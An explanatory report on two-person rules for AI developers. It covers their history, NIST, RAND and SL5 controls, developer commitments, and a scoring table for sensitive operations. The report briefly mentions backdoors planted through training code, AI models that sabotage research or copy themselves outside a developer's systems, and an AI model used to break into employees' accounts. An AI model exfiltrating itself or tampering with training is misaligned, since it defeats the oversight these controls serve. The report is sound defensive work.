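# Multi-party authorization and two-person rules for sensitive operations at AI developers

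## What a two-person rule is and what it protects against

Multi-party authorization is a rule, enforced by a system or a procedure, that an operation runs only after two or more authorized people agree to it. A two-person rule is the case with exactly two. Banks, armies, casinos, drug manufacturers and large software companies all use some version of multi-party authorization. At an AI developer, the relevant operations include copying a model out of its protected environment, altering how a model is trained, and changing what the public service runs.

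*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, found that the rule's name varies by trade. Bankers call it segregation of duties, computing people call it separation of duties, and casinos and drug makers call it dual concurrence. In most office versions, a requester asks for the operation and a different person, the approver, must agree to it. Banks call these two people the maker and the checker. When more than two people share the power, they usually use a quorum, or M-of-N, rule, which requires any M of the N named holders to act together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to do this mathematically. If a secret is split into twenty shares with a threshold of eight, any eight shares recover it, while seven reveal nothing.

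### Three forms of the rule

People use the phrase "two-person rule" for three arrangements that give quite different protection.

The strictest two-person rules require both people to be present for the whole act. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance of the material by at least two authorized people, each able to spot a wrong procedure.

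Approval before the act is looser and much more common in computing. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a design in which nobody has standing access to critical production systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. This approval covers a period of time rather than a particular command, so the requester may well work alone during that period. Approving the exact operation, such as sending a specific file to a specific destination, is stricter and slower. Either kind can become rubber-stamp approval, in which the approver makes no check that could have led to refusal.

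Review after the act means that somebody checks a log or a count once the operation has run. Strictly speaking, this is not multi-party authorization, because one person's approval was enough to run the operation. Review can deter misuse, and it can detect misuse if somebody actually checks. In January 2009 a researcher took 22 vials from Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory, and by Pedersen's account the laboratory did not know they were missing until US customs officers found them in the trunk of his car almost four months later. Later review is tolerable for acts the developer can undo but a poor fit for irreversible ones. It normally accompanies break-glass access, which is emergency access that skips the usual approval and leaves a record for someone to examine.

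### From bank vaults to missile silos

Pedersen's review traces the two-person rule to nineteenth-century commerce, about a century before the Cold War missile crews with two keys that popular accounts cite as its origin. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried gold from London toward Paris in safes with two locks, each needing its own key. It kept the keys at opposite ends of the train journey so that nobody on board could open a safe. The locks were sound, but the railway was careless with the keys, and thieves took the gold. A contact inside the company supplied a wax impression of the London key, and the gang's leader copied the other one, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

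American safe-deposit companies later made joint control an industry norm to protect themselves against customers' claims of theft that they could not disprove. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised companies never to keep a key to a rented box and to open and close the vault in the presence of two people. It also complained of attendants who handled both keys while the customer was out of sight, a problem that auditors of software approvals would recognize today. By 1914 an Illinois company could tell the courts that its boxes were routinely opened only by the customer and the company acting together.

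Pedersen found no record of two-person control for military assets before June 1962, when President Kennedy issued a memorandum on coded locks for nuclear weapons held by NATO members. An attachment by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four aims, the first of which was to safeguard the weapons against "actions by an individual psychotic". Pedersen's theory is that the armed forces and other industries borrowed the idea from banks. This is plausible, but he has no document showing the transfer, and all his sources are Western.

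### The nuclear rule

The nuclear rule has one version for the technicians who handle weapons and another for the crews who would launch them.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two people to be present whenever technicians have authorized access to a weapon. Both need a clearance and a certificate of personal reliability, both must know the task, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized action. Most of the protection comes from that last condition. A guard who watches a technician without understanding the work would bring the number of people to two but would miss a wrong connection. Pedersen noticed that a Navy-sponsored report of 1979 lacks the condition, while later Air Force instructions include it, so the services may well have added it with experience.

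The rule also applies to places. NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)* defines a no-lone zone as a space that, when staffed, must hold two or more suitably cleared people who stay within sight of each other. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, since superseded, required personnel to report a violation whenever a lone individual in the zone had the *opportunity* to tamper with a weapon, even if no one touched it. The same test can be applied to computer systems by looking for single-person paths, meaning any route by which one person can still complete an operation that is supposed to need two.

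Launch crews rely more on hardware to enforce the rule. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*, the two officers must turn their keys and three other switches simultaneously to send one "launch vote", and the missile needs votes from two separate crews. These controls govern how people carry out a launch order, but the decision to give one is the president's alone.

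Another provision worth copying is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). It bars people from any two-person team that could get near a nuclear weapon if they have access to a category of information that includes ways to bypass the weapon's protections. The instruction gives no reason, but presumably someone with that knowledge could do something wrong without their partner recognizing it.

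### What an AI developer has to protect

A developer has three things to protect, and one person with broad access endangers each of them differently.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model outside the developer's control. Weight export means moving a usable copy out of the environment that protects it. A person who can both read the weights and send data out can do this alone, and the developer cannot get the copy back. In an opinion piece on security at AI laboratories, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish cite two leaks. LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan a week after its announcement, and a large model from the developer Mistral leaked in January 2024. Mistral had reportedly shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them leaked it. An approval rule inside Mistral could have governed the decision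 to share the model, but it would not have stopped the other company's employee. These cases are therefore better evidence that people leak weights than that requiring a second person's approval would have prevented the leaks.

The training pipeline is the code, data, settings and machines used to produce a finished model. Volkov and colleagues name one threat to it as someone inserting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. An engineer who can change the training data and start a run without anyone else checking could plant one, and every later copy of the model might carry it. A backdoor may also go unnoticed for much longer than a theft.

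Production deployment means putting a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), a safety filter or supporting code into the service that users reach. One person with full control of that service could switch off a safety filter for every user or lock out their colleagues. In a 2008 case described in Pedersen's review, Terry Childs, the only administrator with the passwords to San Francisco's computer network, shut the city out of it for weeks and at first refused to hand them over, even from jail.

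Anthropic argued in 2023 that two-party control should cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and said it was still building its own controls.

### Five threats

A two-person rule can stop a malicious insider who acts alone, provided it covers the operation and leaves no way for one person to bypass it. In March 2015, Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz locked the cockpit door after the captain went to the restroom, then flew the aircraft into the French Alps. US airlines already kept two people in the cockpit as a matter of practice, but Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, did not require it. Canada and the United States made the practice mandatory soon afterwards. European pilots objected that the second person might be a crew member who had less vetting and could not fly, and many thought the rule created more risk than it removed.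 This is a serious concern when the second person gains dangerous access by being there, but much less so when an approver can agree to an operation without being able to carry it out, which is a reason to build software approvals that way.

How often the rule has stopped a lone insider is something nobody can count, as Pedersen concedes, because the acts did not happen.

A system can't distinguish an attacker using a stolen account from the employee who owns it. With one such account, an attacker can therefore get only as far as a single malicious insider could, by submitting a request that still needs someone else's approval. To go further, the attacker needs a second account or an approver who trusts the familiar name and approves the request. The rule therefore makes this attack harder but doesn't rule it out. In a physical equivalent from 2004, an insider at the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic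 City stole an employee's access card and gave it to a robber, who needed only that card to get in. The insider also told the robber when the deposit bag would be in the cashiers' office.

Honest mistakes are probably the most frequent problem a two-person rule protects against. A second person catches a mistake if they know enough to see it and take the time to look. Pedersen describes an experimental system, ISE-T, that goes further by requiring two administrators to make each change independently and discarding anything that does not match. That should catch slips, but it will not catch an error that both people share, for instance because they followed the same faulty instructions.

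A plain two-person rule does not stop two insiders who collude. When ISE-T's designers asked users to plant a back door, the system detected every attempt because no two users chose the same kind of back door in the same place. Two users who had agreed beforehand could have made identical changes and passed. The rule does force a would-be thief to recruit an accomplice, and approaching the wrong colleague may end the plot.

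Coercion of both holders is worse still, because it works even when both are honest. Shortly after 6:30 a.m. on November 26, 1983, six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards each knew part of the vault combination and held keys. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both of them, the guards gave in, and the gang left with three tons of gold. Another employee had given the gang a key to the front door, details of the alarm, and the identities of the two guards who shared control of the vault, so the robbers knew exactly which two people to threaten.

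Chris Ward, an official at the Northern Bank in Belfast, and his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, both had keys to the vault. On the evening of 19 December 2004, robbers went to the men's homes and seized Ward's family and McMullan's wife. The two men worked through the next day as instructed, waited until the other staff left at six, and let the gang in. The gang took £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part, but a court acquitted him, so the case is evidence about coercion rather than proven inside help, which only Brink's-Mat shows.

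In both robberies the attackers could reach both holders within a short time, and neither holder could safely raise an alarm. Some procedures address this. Pedersen cites a security consultant's advice to credit unions on opening a branch, in which one employee goes in alone while a second watches from outside and stays on the phone with the first. A robber waiting inside can threaten the first employee but cannot open the vault without the second, who is out of reach and calls the police if the all-clear does not come on time. A gang that took hostages at both employees' homes the night before would probably still defeat this procedure, and Pedersen found no early document that considers this kind of coercion. Those documents call for honest employees, but honesty was no protection against the Belfast gang, which coerced employees through their families.

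### Sandia's three design questions

Pedersen reduces the design of such a control to three questions. The first is what threatens the asset. A petty thief has burglary tools and some smooth talk, while a state has time and money, so a control that is ample against the thief may be trivial for the state to defeat. For model weights, the research institute RAND has defined security levels by the attackers they protect against, from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states).

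Pedersen separates engineered controls, such as a safe with two locks, from human ones, which depend on people following a procedure. The digital counterpart of the safe is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them only under set conditions, which can include approval by several people. In the eight industries he reviewed, Pedersen found no sign that anyone had formally asked whether two-person control suited the threats they faced. They seem to have adopted it mostly because it was the customary way to protect valuable things.

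His last question is how an organization knows that the holders are protecting their own access. Vetting is the usual answer, but it is only a partial one. Childs, for example, had both an expert-level networking certificate and a conviction for aggravated burglary. How holders handle their keys each day matters at least as much. An approver who lends a colleague a security token to save time, or leaves an approval screen unlocked over lunch, gives one person both halves of the control, much as the railway clerk in Folkestone did with his cupboard.

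## What security standards and AI developers' commitments require

Published rules for AI developers rarely specify which operations need a second person. Some let the developer choose the operations. Others specify which attacker a developer must be able to stop, but not how. The few that do name an operation mostly cover access to model weights, so a developer can follow many of these rules in good faith and still let one person perform sensitive operations alone.

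### NIST's dual-authorization controls

Security teams often build on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", for US government systems. NIST calls the two-person rule *dual authorization*, and several entries in the catalogue use the term.

The general entry is AC-3(2), where AC stands for access control. It requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for certain privileged commands or other actions, but NIST leaves each organization to list them. A developer could satisfy the wording by requiring two people to delete payroll records, even if one person could copy the model weights alone. Readers therefore need to see a company's list to know what its claim to implement AC-3(2) covers.

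CM-5(4), in NIST's configuration-management family, requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes to system components and to system-level information such as operating procedures. The organization again chooses which components and information are covered. Both people must have the expertise to tell whether the change correctly carries out what the organization agreed to, and both are accountable for it. This is close to the nuclear rule's condition that each person must be able to recognize a wrong act. AC-3(2) has no such condition, so an approver who has the right permissions but doesn't understand the request would satisfy it.

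CM-5(4) is a much better model for changes to training code, where a backdoor may look like any other line. But its wording doesn't quite fit software. Read literally, it requires both people to take part in making the change, whereas at most software companies one engineer writes the change, another approves it, and an automated system installs it.

In both entries, NIST suggests rotating the duty among different people to reduce the risk of collusion. Under AC-3(2), it also advises organizations to weigh the risk of delay from requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

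NIST also has a dual-authorization control for audit records, and AC-3(2) refers readers to the controls on backups and on wiping storage media. A developer focused on weight export could easily overlook these. An engineer who can erase logs without a second person's approval could exploit a gap in the main rule and leave no trace, and one who can destroy backups without approval could do lasting damage without exporting anything.

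One entry, CA-6(2), is unusual in calling for an approver from another organization. That person joins the organization's own officials in deciding whether a whole system may operate, a decision NIST normally assigns to a senior official. NIST thinks this may be necessary when the other organization has a stake in the outcome. A private developer would have to adapt the entry, since NIST wrote it for agencies whose authorizing officials must be federal employees. It might suit decisions that are rare enough for an outsider to take part, such as whether a new data center may hold model weights.

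These controls do not by themselves bind an AI company. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, but the companion volume on baselines (NIST, 2020) says it is optional for nongovernmental organizations. Baselines are NIST's starter sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. None includes AC-3(2) or CM-5(4), so meeting even the high baseline does not show that an organization requires two-person approval. NIST's August 2025 update to the catalogue added three controls and revised one, none of them about dual authorization.

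### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each is meant to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 adds professional criminals who go after easy targets, SL3 adds organized criminal groups and insiders, SL4 adds the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 adds top-priority state operations. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The summary counts 38 distinct attack vectors in the report and describes the security systems recommended for each level as preliminary.

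SL3 is the lowest level that covers insider threats, and so the lowest at which a two-person rule has an obvious use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) provides a full set of controls for this level. It adapts 262 controls from the NIST catalogue to address 31 attack vectors that RAND's researchers rate as highly feasible. The researchers designed the set so that a developer could implement it step by step within six to twelve months. The report is a research proposal and has no legal force.

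A security level describes an outcome, so a company that announces it is "working toward SL3" has not said who must approve an export of model weights. Using NIST's controls does not specify this either, because they leave blanks for the company to fill in. Assessing such a claim requires knowing which dual-authorization controls the company has adopted and how it has filled in the blanks.

### The SL5 draft

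*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) probably contains the most demanding two-person requirements written for AI developers. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, released version 0.1 in March 2026. The group wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion, and a state's infrastructure. Their main use case is a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. They argue that at that point, a model's value lies increasingly in the research it does inside the company, and rival states have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it.

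The draft adds to NIST's catalogue and partly specifies which operations AC-3(2) should cover. Organizations still write their own list, but with emphasis on operations that involve "covered models" or the cryptographic keys protecting them. A covered model is one that has passed a capability threshold that the developer sets, so the developer still has considerable say over which operations the rule covers.

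For operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues also require at least one of the two people to be a custodian in SenL-5, the highest of their five tiers of vetting and monitoring. They want the rule enforced technically, either by splitting a secret so that no single person knows all of it or by running approvals through software. A written policy would not be enough. They require a second person because private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can, so any one employee might be working for a state. They list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

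The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in its "Red Zones." These are physically hardened areas, modeled on the US government's secure facilities for intelligence material, and they contain every system with network access to protected information. Only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one tier below, needs a continuous escort from a SenL-5 holder, and the company logs what they do. The wording is not entirely clear on whether one SenL-5 holder escorting one visitor meets the two-person requirement. A cautious developer would assume it doesn't, since a visiting repair technician is unlikely to notice the escort doing something wrong.

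Two technical measures strengthen the approvals. The draft prohibits interactive coding in the Weight Enclaves, the inner part of the network where systems handle covered weights directly, and requires staff to test and sign all code before it runs there. Otherwise, an engineer with an approved session could type commands the approver never saw. The draft also requires a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave over the network, intended to hold even if other defenses fail. Two colluding custodians might still approve a transfer on encrypted physical media, the permitted route for large transfers, but they could not quietly send the weights over the network.

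The draft has much less on changes to the training pipeline. Its configuration-management section has one entry, on the list of software permitted to run, and omits CM-5(4), probably because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Requiring a second reviewer takes much less time. The version also has no measures specifically for AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves outside the developer's systems, although Thiergart and colleagues treat such models as a kind of insider threat.

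The draft's acknowledgments list security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security official from Google DeepMind. Being listed does not imply endorsement, according to the acknowledgments, and no company has bound itself to the standard by helping with it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding requirement to give the most capable models adequate cybersecurity.

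The code's security measures cover insiders as well as outside attackers. Signatories limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, audit that access at least every six months, and run background checks on staff who could reach the weights. They also use multi-factor authentication, which makes one person prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a hardware key, but doesn't stop that person from acting alone. The code doesn't specify a second approver, so a signatory could probably comply while letting each authorized employee work unsupervised.

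### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's 2023 call for two-party control is still the broadest statement any of these companies has made. Anthropic argued that even new laboratories without a large company's resources could adopt such controls. To give the controls legal force, it proposed that governments require them of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. Because most developers rent their computers from those same cloud providers, it reasoned, the effect would be similar to broad regulation of the market. Anthropic gave no completion date for its own controls and did not list the systems they would cover, so outsiders could not check whether it had finished.

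Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, and reported that its security measures included two-party authorization for access to model weights.

Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic committed to making its models highly protected against most attackers trying to steal their weights. The policy listed these attackers: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

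It also excluded some employees. The policy classified insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" by their access, not their skill. Basic insiders had no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders had permanent access or could request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but declared sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with insiders working under pressure from a state. It added the exclusion in an update dated May 14, eight days before it activated ASL-3.

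The scope of ASL-3 excluded the people a two-party rule for weight access is meant to restrain, namely employees who can request that access. Anthropic can still require two-party authorization for access without promising that it will stop everyone it applies to. The ASL-3 scope covered only those Anthropic was prepared to say it could stop, which did not include an engineer who persuades a colleague to approve a request.

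RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, but Anthropic's ASL-3, despite its similar name, left out the insiders with the best opportunity to carry out an attack. Treating the two as equivalent would overstate what Anthropic claimed.

The exclusion matters more the more people it covers. If it covers a few dozen, the promise still applies to most of the workforce. One commentator pointed out at the time that excluding a large share of the technical staff would also weaken the promise about outside criminals, who commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. A developer that copies this kind of exclusion should therefore state how many people it covers and keep the number low.

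Anthropic issued a rewritten policy in February 2026, so the ASL-3 wording is best read as a record of its 2025 commitments.

### The dispute over ASL-3 and cloud providers

In November 2025 an outside critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. The critic said that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but its weights ran in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to the critic, a senior executive at one of those companies could give an espionage team there nearly unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights. As evidence that such a team could extract them, the critic cited an Anthropic paper on the protections that data centers would need, most of which were not yet standard practice.

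Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer answered that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including cloud providers, and that it had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. In a brief later response, he pointed to the May 14 update that had excluded sophisticated insiders.

A second Anthropic employee relied on the same exclusion. He argued that people outside the company can be insiders if they have authorized access, so the scenario was out of scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI capability. The critic answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He guessed that on the broader reading the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000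 people, instead of the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. The employee disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights.

The policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to *systems that process* model weights. The employee said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the *weights*, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy was worded differently. The difference is very large at a cloud provider, where many technicians and managers can reach the machines but presumably almost none have permission to access the weights. If the exclusion covers only people with that permission, the promise covers the technicians and managers, and the critic's objection stands unless the machines can resist them. The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

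The participants did not settle whether the machines can resist them. One defender of the cloud providers cited Amazon's Nitro System, a server design with no mechanism for Amazon staff to read customer data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Both may be right, because a server can prevent an administrator who logs in from reading customer data and still be vulnerable to someone who takes it apart.

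The critic did not call Anthropic's choice reckless. He estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and nobody in the exchange claimed that a theft had happened. He seems to have had the better case on the wording, since an Anthropic employee could not explain it. Outsiders can't tell who was right about the security of the data centers, because the evidence that would settle it is confidential.

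A developer's two-person rule covers only people who have to submit a request to its approval system. A technician in another company's data center can open a server without submitting a request, so the developer needs either hardware that protects the model weights from the data center's operator or a contract that requires the operator's staff to follow a two-person rule of their own.

### What other developers have published

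In a 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that staff needed approval from more than one party to access sensitive resources, such as the storage that holds model weights, and that this access expired after a set period. Anthropic had recommended a similar design a year earlier. The post describes OpenAI's practice at the time and does not commit the company to continuing it.

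The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, included a security level called "no unilateral access". At that level, the company would change its tools so that people outside the core research team could not reach raw model weights alone, with exceptions for business need. The restriction did not cover the core team, who know the weights best. In its 2025 versions, the company dropped these descriptions, including the explicit limit on acting alone. It instead tied each dangerous capability to a RAND security level, which made its goals easier to compare with other companies' goals.

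The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 describe security in more general terms. Meta would limit access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts. Microsoft would restrict the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. xAI aimed for security good enough to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. None of these commitments includes a two-person rule. Limiting access is worthwhile and makes such a rule easier to run later, but each person who still has access can act alone.

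Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic completely rewrote its own nine months after the ASL-3 update. Anyone relying on a company's wording should check the document's date.

The table compares the provisions that bear most directly on who must approve.

| Text | Operation covered | Number of people | Attacker assumed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AC-3(2) | Privileged commands and other actions the organization lists | Two, both authorized | Insiders | Voluntary for companies |
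| NIST, CM-5(4) | Changes to components and information the organization lists | Two, both qualified | None named, but warns of collusion | Voluntary for companies |
| Thiergart and colleagues, dual authorization | Operations the developer lists, mainly on covered models and their keys | Two; for weights, at least one top-tier custodian | States' top-priority operations, including insiders | Voluntary draft |
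| Thiergart and colleagues, Red Zones | Being in a room with access to protected systems | Two, present at all times | States' top-priority operations, including insiders | Voluntary draft |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Access to unreleased weights | No second person specified | Outside attackers and insiders | Voluntary to sign; helps show compliance with a binding duty |
| Anthropic, 2023 | All systems that develop, train, host or deploy frontier models | Two | Advanced attackers and insiders | Company statement |
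| Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, 2025 | Access to model weights | Two | Criminals, corporate spies and others, but not insiders who have or can request access | Company policy, since rewritten |
| OpenAI's infrastructure post, 2024 | Access to sensitive resources, including weight storage | More than one approving party | Not tied to one attacker | Company description |

### Reports of lax internal access at OpenAI

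A developer's published description may cover only a small part of what its staff can access. In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report, based on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that the company had long made information widely available internally. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. The same people said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

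Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. This is the most serious of the allegations for a two-person rule, because an engineer who alters a testing environment without review may accidentally create a way for one person to bypass the rule.

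Some staff had been raising concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to the report, some of them came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

OpenAI disputed the extent of the problem. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of its code. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced plans for another internal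 "security sprint".

These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and much of what they describe is in the past. They also do not contradict OpenAI's 2024 post, because the complaints are about who could read code and documents, and none of the sources claimed that one person could export the weights. But a rule that covers only weights leaves code and documents exposed. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information for China. A rule limited to weight export would not have covered those documents.

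The arrest of an OpenAI engineer raises the same problem. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Requiring a second person for every such search would halt ordinary work, so a developer has to rely on narrower access and monitoring instead.

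In the same Reuters report, the security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers had used an Anthropic AI model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Nobody reported that the researchers tried to approve anything, but an intruder with several employees' accounts might be able to act as both requester and approver.

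## Choosing which operations need a second person

NIST and Thiergart et al. both leave the developer to decide which operations need two people. A developer can do this by listing every operation that can copy, alter or release a model, scoring each one, and then working out how many approvals the list would require on a normal day.

### Listing the operations

The list should name operations rather than systems. A storage system may let an engineer check a file's size or copy the file to a laptop, and only the copying needs a second person.

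*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk at each stage of a system's life, and the controls that RAND lists for model weights include regular backups. Backups protect against loss, but it is easy to overlook that each one is another full copy of the weights. Restoring a backup to a new location should therefore require a second person, just as exporting the weights should.

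A release can also be internal and reach only one person. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, and that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety filters. An engineer who gives a colleague access to one of these versions has released a dangerous model to one more person, even though the weights have not moved.

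If only weight exports need a second person, one employee could still grant a contractor access to a sensitive model. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, on the day of that limited release, an unauthorized group reached the model through access given to an outside contractor. The article is a secondary source, but the route is plausible, and using a model this way does not require exporting anything.

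The list should also include operations that weaken other protections. For each operation on the list, the developer can ask what an employee would have to change to perform it alone. The employee might raise a network limit, delete a log, or add a friend to the list of approvers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for the owners of such rules in public documents about AI developers. The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands and isolated test environments in some detail, but do not specify who writes the policies these mechanisms enforce, though companies may have owners for them internally. A developer that cannot name the owner of a rule should find out who can edit it before going any further.

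### Five questions for each operation

The developer then asks five questions about each operation: whether it can be undone, how much harm it could do, whether anyone would notice in time, how often people do it, and how quickly it must happen. A scale from 0 to 2 is enough to score reversibility, harm and detection.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, fully | Partly, or at high cost | No |
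| How much harm could it do? | Wasted work for one team | Harm to users or to the company | Loss of control over a powerful model, or harm well beyond the company |
| Would anyone notice in time? | Almost certainly | Probably | Probably not |

The total score determines the approval tier. An operation that scores 0 to 2 needs no approval, and one that scores 3 or 4 needs one approver besides the requester. An operation that scores 5 or 6 needs a quorum, such as three of five named people, with at least one member from outside the requester's reporting line. These cutoffs are a judgment, and a developer with more staff or more to lose could reasonably lower them.

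An operation's frequency and urgency do not count toward its total score. If common operations scored lower, a developer could exempt a dangerous one just because its engineers perform it often. Frequency and urgency are still worth recording, because they show where the approval process will fail unless the developer redesigns the operation.

Noticing "in time" means noticing before the harm becomes irreversible. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about 13 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues raise concerns that include a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which may be too slow given how fast AI agents act. An alarm after half an hour could stop slow tampering with a dataset, but the model would already have been transferred.

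An operation that removes a protection should get the score of the worst act the protection prevents. Suppose a developer caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at one megabit per second. Copying the same terabyte would then take about three months, compared with nine days at 10 megabits. An engineer could present that increase as a routine configuration change, but it makes theft about as practical as a direct export would, so it needs the same approval.

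### Fifteen operations, scored

The table applies the questions to a hypothetical large developer. The frequencies are invented, and a real developer should replace them with counts from its own logs. The scores assume the developer monitors its systems and limits outgoing traffic, so they would be higher at a company that does neither. Reward code grades a model's outputs during training and so shapes what the model learns to do. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.

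| Operation | Undo | Harm | Notice | Total | How often | Can wait | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export weights from the protected environment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Monthly | Days | Quorum |
| Raise the network transfer limit around the weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Monthly | Days | Quorum |
| Change the approval rules or the list of approvers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Monthly | Days | Quorum |
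| Use the decryption key by hand, outside an approved service | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | A few times a year | Hours | Quorum |
| Place a model in a partner's data center | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | A few times a year | Weeks | Quorum |
| Delete logs before they expire | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Yearly | Days | Quorum |
| Change training data or reward code for a main training run | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 a day | Hours | One approver per change, and a quorum to start the run |
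| Read raw weights in person | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 a day | Hours | One approver |
| Install new code on a service that reads weights | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 a day | Hours | One approver |
| Replace a checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 a day | Hours | One approver |
| Give an employee access to a model without safety filters | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 a day | A day | One approver |
| Switch off a safety filter for all users | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Monthly | Hours | One approver |
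| Edit the public service's system prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 a day | Hours | One approver |
| Switch on a stricter safety filter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Weekly | Minutes | None |
| Change data or code for a small experiment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Hundreds a day | Minutes | None |

Training changes deserve their high score because, as Delaney and colleagues warn, someone who tampers with training data, reward environments or training code could do damage that compounds over time and is difficult to detect. But a quorum cannot meet eight times a day to review them, and a member from outside the team might not understand the code. Under the compromise in the table, one qualified colleague reviews each change, and the quorum meets once, before the main run starts, to confirm that every change in the final version had that review. This is weaker than the score calls for, because the quorum would catch a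 change that bypassed review but probably would not recognize a backdoor that the reviewer had missed.

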